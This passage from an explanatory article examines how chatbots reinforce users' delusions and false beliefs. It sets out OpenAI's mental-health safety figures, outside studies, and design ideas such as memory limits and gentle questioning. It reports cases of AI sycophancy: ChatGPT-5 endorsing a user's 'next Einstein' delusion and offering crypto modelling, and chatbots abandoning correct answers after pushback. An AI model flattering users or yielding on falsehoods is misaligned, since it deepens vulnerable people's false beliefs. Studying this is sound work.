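| Area | Replies that met OpenAI's rules, August version | Same test, October version | Drop in rule-breaking replies in real use | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
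| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | About 80% | 42% |

The first row shows how much the result depends on the measure. Rule-breaking replies fell by almost 90% in the automated test, from 73% to 8%, but by 65% in real use. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test and used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model learned those guidelines. The clinicians' ratings are a useful outside check, although they compare the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time.

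In an addendum to its safety report, OpenAI names the earlier model in the comparison as the version of 15 August, which is the warmer one. It gives no score for the cooler GPT-5 that came before, so we can't tell from the 27% whether the friendlier tone had made matters worse.

Stricter guardrails would also interrupt more people who are well. OpenAI estimates that about one in 10,000 messages shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. The company makes a similar point by comparing its task to screening for a rare disease.

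Guardrails also miss people who seem cheerful. In a study covered by eWeek (*Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*), a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist posed as patients in chats with ChatGPT-5. One claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered something called "Digitospirit". The chatbot went along with it and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. A few role-played chats can't show how often guardrails fail, but this one resembles the real logs, in which chatbots often attached grand significance to users' ideas.

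Researchers outside OpenAI have also found improvement. Digital Trends, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites a study from the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 did substantially better than GPT-4o, and a finding by the non-profit laboratory Transluce that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. Both results agree with *DelusionEval*, where GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. Asked in February 2026 whether toning down sycophancy would help, Osler said "we need to wait and see". These results suggest that OpenAI's changes did help with open delusions.

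The gains may not last, since Sol's lower self-harm score in August 2026 shows that a new model can do worse than an earlier one. OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, so the decline may have been brief, or the two tests may differ. GPT-6 began replacing GPT-5.6 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 7 October, so the August figures already describe an older product.

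A chatbot also has to keep resisting a false claim when the user insists on it. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M in which chatbots at first rejected obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, but gave in after a few rounds of pushback. The university says that companies have made substantial changes since the study.

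### Shorter conversations and less memory

Even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could strengthen a false belief. Augustin and colleagues describe an "amplification spiral" in which chatbots act sycophantically, mirror the user's language, and generate content tailored to that user. Limits on length and memory would leave less material for the mirroring and tailoring.

Tests on models give some support for such limits. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 behaved worse when it received hundreds of earlier messages. In the SycoDrift test, a short profile of the user made most models more likely to agree when they shouldn't. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 15 reported cases and found that conversations often escalated from practical use to fixation, with memory features strengthening the user's conviction. OpenAI was more cautious after the GPT-4o episode,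 saying that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

None of this shows that a limit would protect people. To find out, researchers would have to give some users shorter conversations or a chatbot without memory, then compare their beliefs with those of other users. OpenAI reported no separate effect for its break reminders, but it did report that its October 2025 models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. This suggests that training can provide some of the protection a time limit is meant to provide.

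Users can already limit a chatbot's memory. Since August 2026 they have been able to restrict an existing ChatGPT project to its own conversations, and temporary chats ignore saved memories by default. These settings would stop a wrong gallery in the saved notes from reappearing, and they would give someone with a growing theory a chatbot with no record of it. But the user has to choose them and can explain the theory again. Osler thinks people should use such settings but doubts that they deal with the social and emotional pull. She told Nautilus that she still loves talking to Claude, even though she writes critically about AI.

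Less memory also has a drawback for people like LLM-Otto, who use a chatbot because it remembers. It would remove some true memories along with the false ones, and the chatbot would be unable to detect that today's story contradicts last week's.

### Between questioning everything and questioning nothing

A chatbot that demanded proof that Osler was nervous about her presentation would be useless to her, but one that never asks for proof will help a user search for an inheritance that doesn't exist. Developers don't have to choose one policy for every statement. A chatbot could reasonably accept the first statement and ask about the second, without knowing whether either is true, based on what the user might do next. Osler will find out tomorrow if she is wrong about the presentation, and little harm will follow, whereas advice on recovering an inheritance that doesn't exist could turn the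 user against her mother.

OpenAI's October 2025 post includes a sample reply in which a chatbot disagrees with a user without dismissing them. The user says that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The chatbot acknowledges the user's fear and says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It offers another explanation, that stress can make normal things feel hostile, and suggests a breathing exercise. It also asks whether the user feels able to talk to a professional, a friend or a relative.

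This is close to what clinicians recommend to families. In *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Feehly reports that Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, advises families not to judge or directly challenge a loved one's beliefs, since that can make the person defensive and distrustful, but not to endorse those beliefs either. OpenAI's reply is blunter, because it contradicts the user in its first few lines. It also tells the user that they are not alone in the conversation and ends with "Let's keep talking". That might calm a frightened person, but it also presents the chatbot as company, which Osler considers a large part of why its agreement is persuasive.

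The chatbot can reject the claim about aircraft because it is impossible, but the Swiss vault could exist, so the chatbot would have to ask about it. In reply to the first message, it could say that the situation sounds stressful, then ask how the user learned of the inheritance and what her mother says about it. If the inheritance is real, the user can mention a will or a letter from a bank, and answering takes her only a few seconds. If it isn't, her answer brings up her mother's denial before the chatbot has suggested a lawyer. When the user later says that her mother is lying, the chatbot could raise the other possibility, that there is nothing to hide.

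There is little evidence on how people respond to such questions. OpenAI graded the chatbot's replies but did not measure what users went on to believe. In the closest experiments, chatbots that disagreed outright or put accuracy first lowered people's confidence, but also their opinion of the chatbot. A gentle question might cause less resentment, but it might also be too weak, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took even neutral replies as approval.

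Morrin and colleagues propose two further measures for people at risk of psychosis: a "reflective check-in" and a digital advance statement that makes a relapse-prevention plan part of how the chatbot behaves. Someone who knows that their illness usually begins with suspicions about the neighbours could record this while well. The chatbot would then have an earlier account from the same person to compare with a later one, which it lacks in most private conversations. The idea is still a proposal, and it can't help people like Torres, who had no history of mental illness and so no reason to write such a statement.

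Evidence that newer models challenge users more often doesn't contradict Osler, who says she can't see how to design a failsafe for personal narratives. Such a failsafe would have to work on a plausible story about a mother or a colleague, and most of the measured progress concerns emergencies and beliefs that sound delusional. SycoDrift comes closest to testing the harder case because it includes distorted claims about private life. Some models in it were much less easily swayed by a user's profile than others, but the researchers had decided in advance which of their invented users were wrong. A chatbot talking to a real user about her mother's vault doesn't have that information, so the most it can do is ask her questions before it helps her look for the money.
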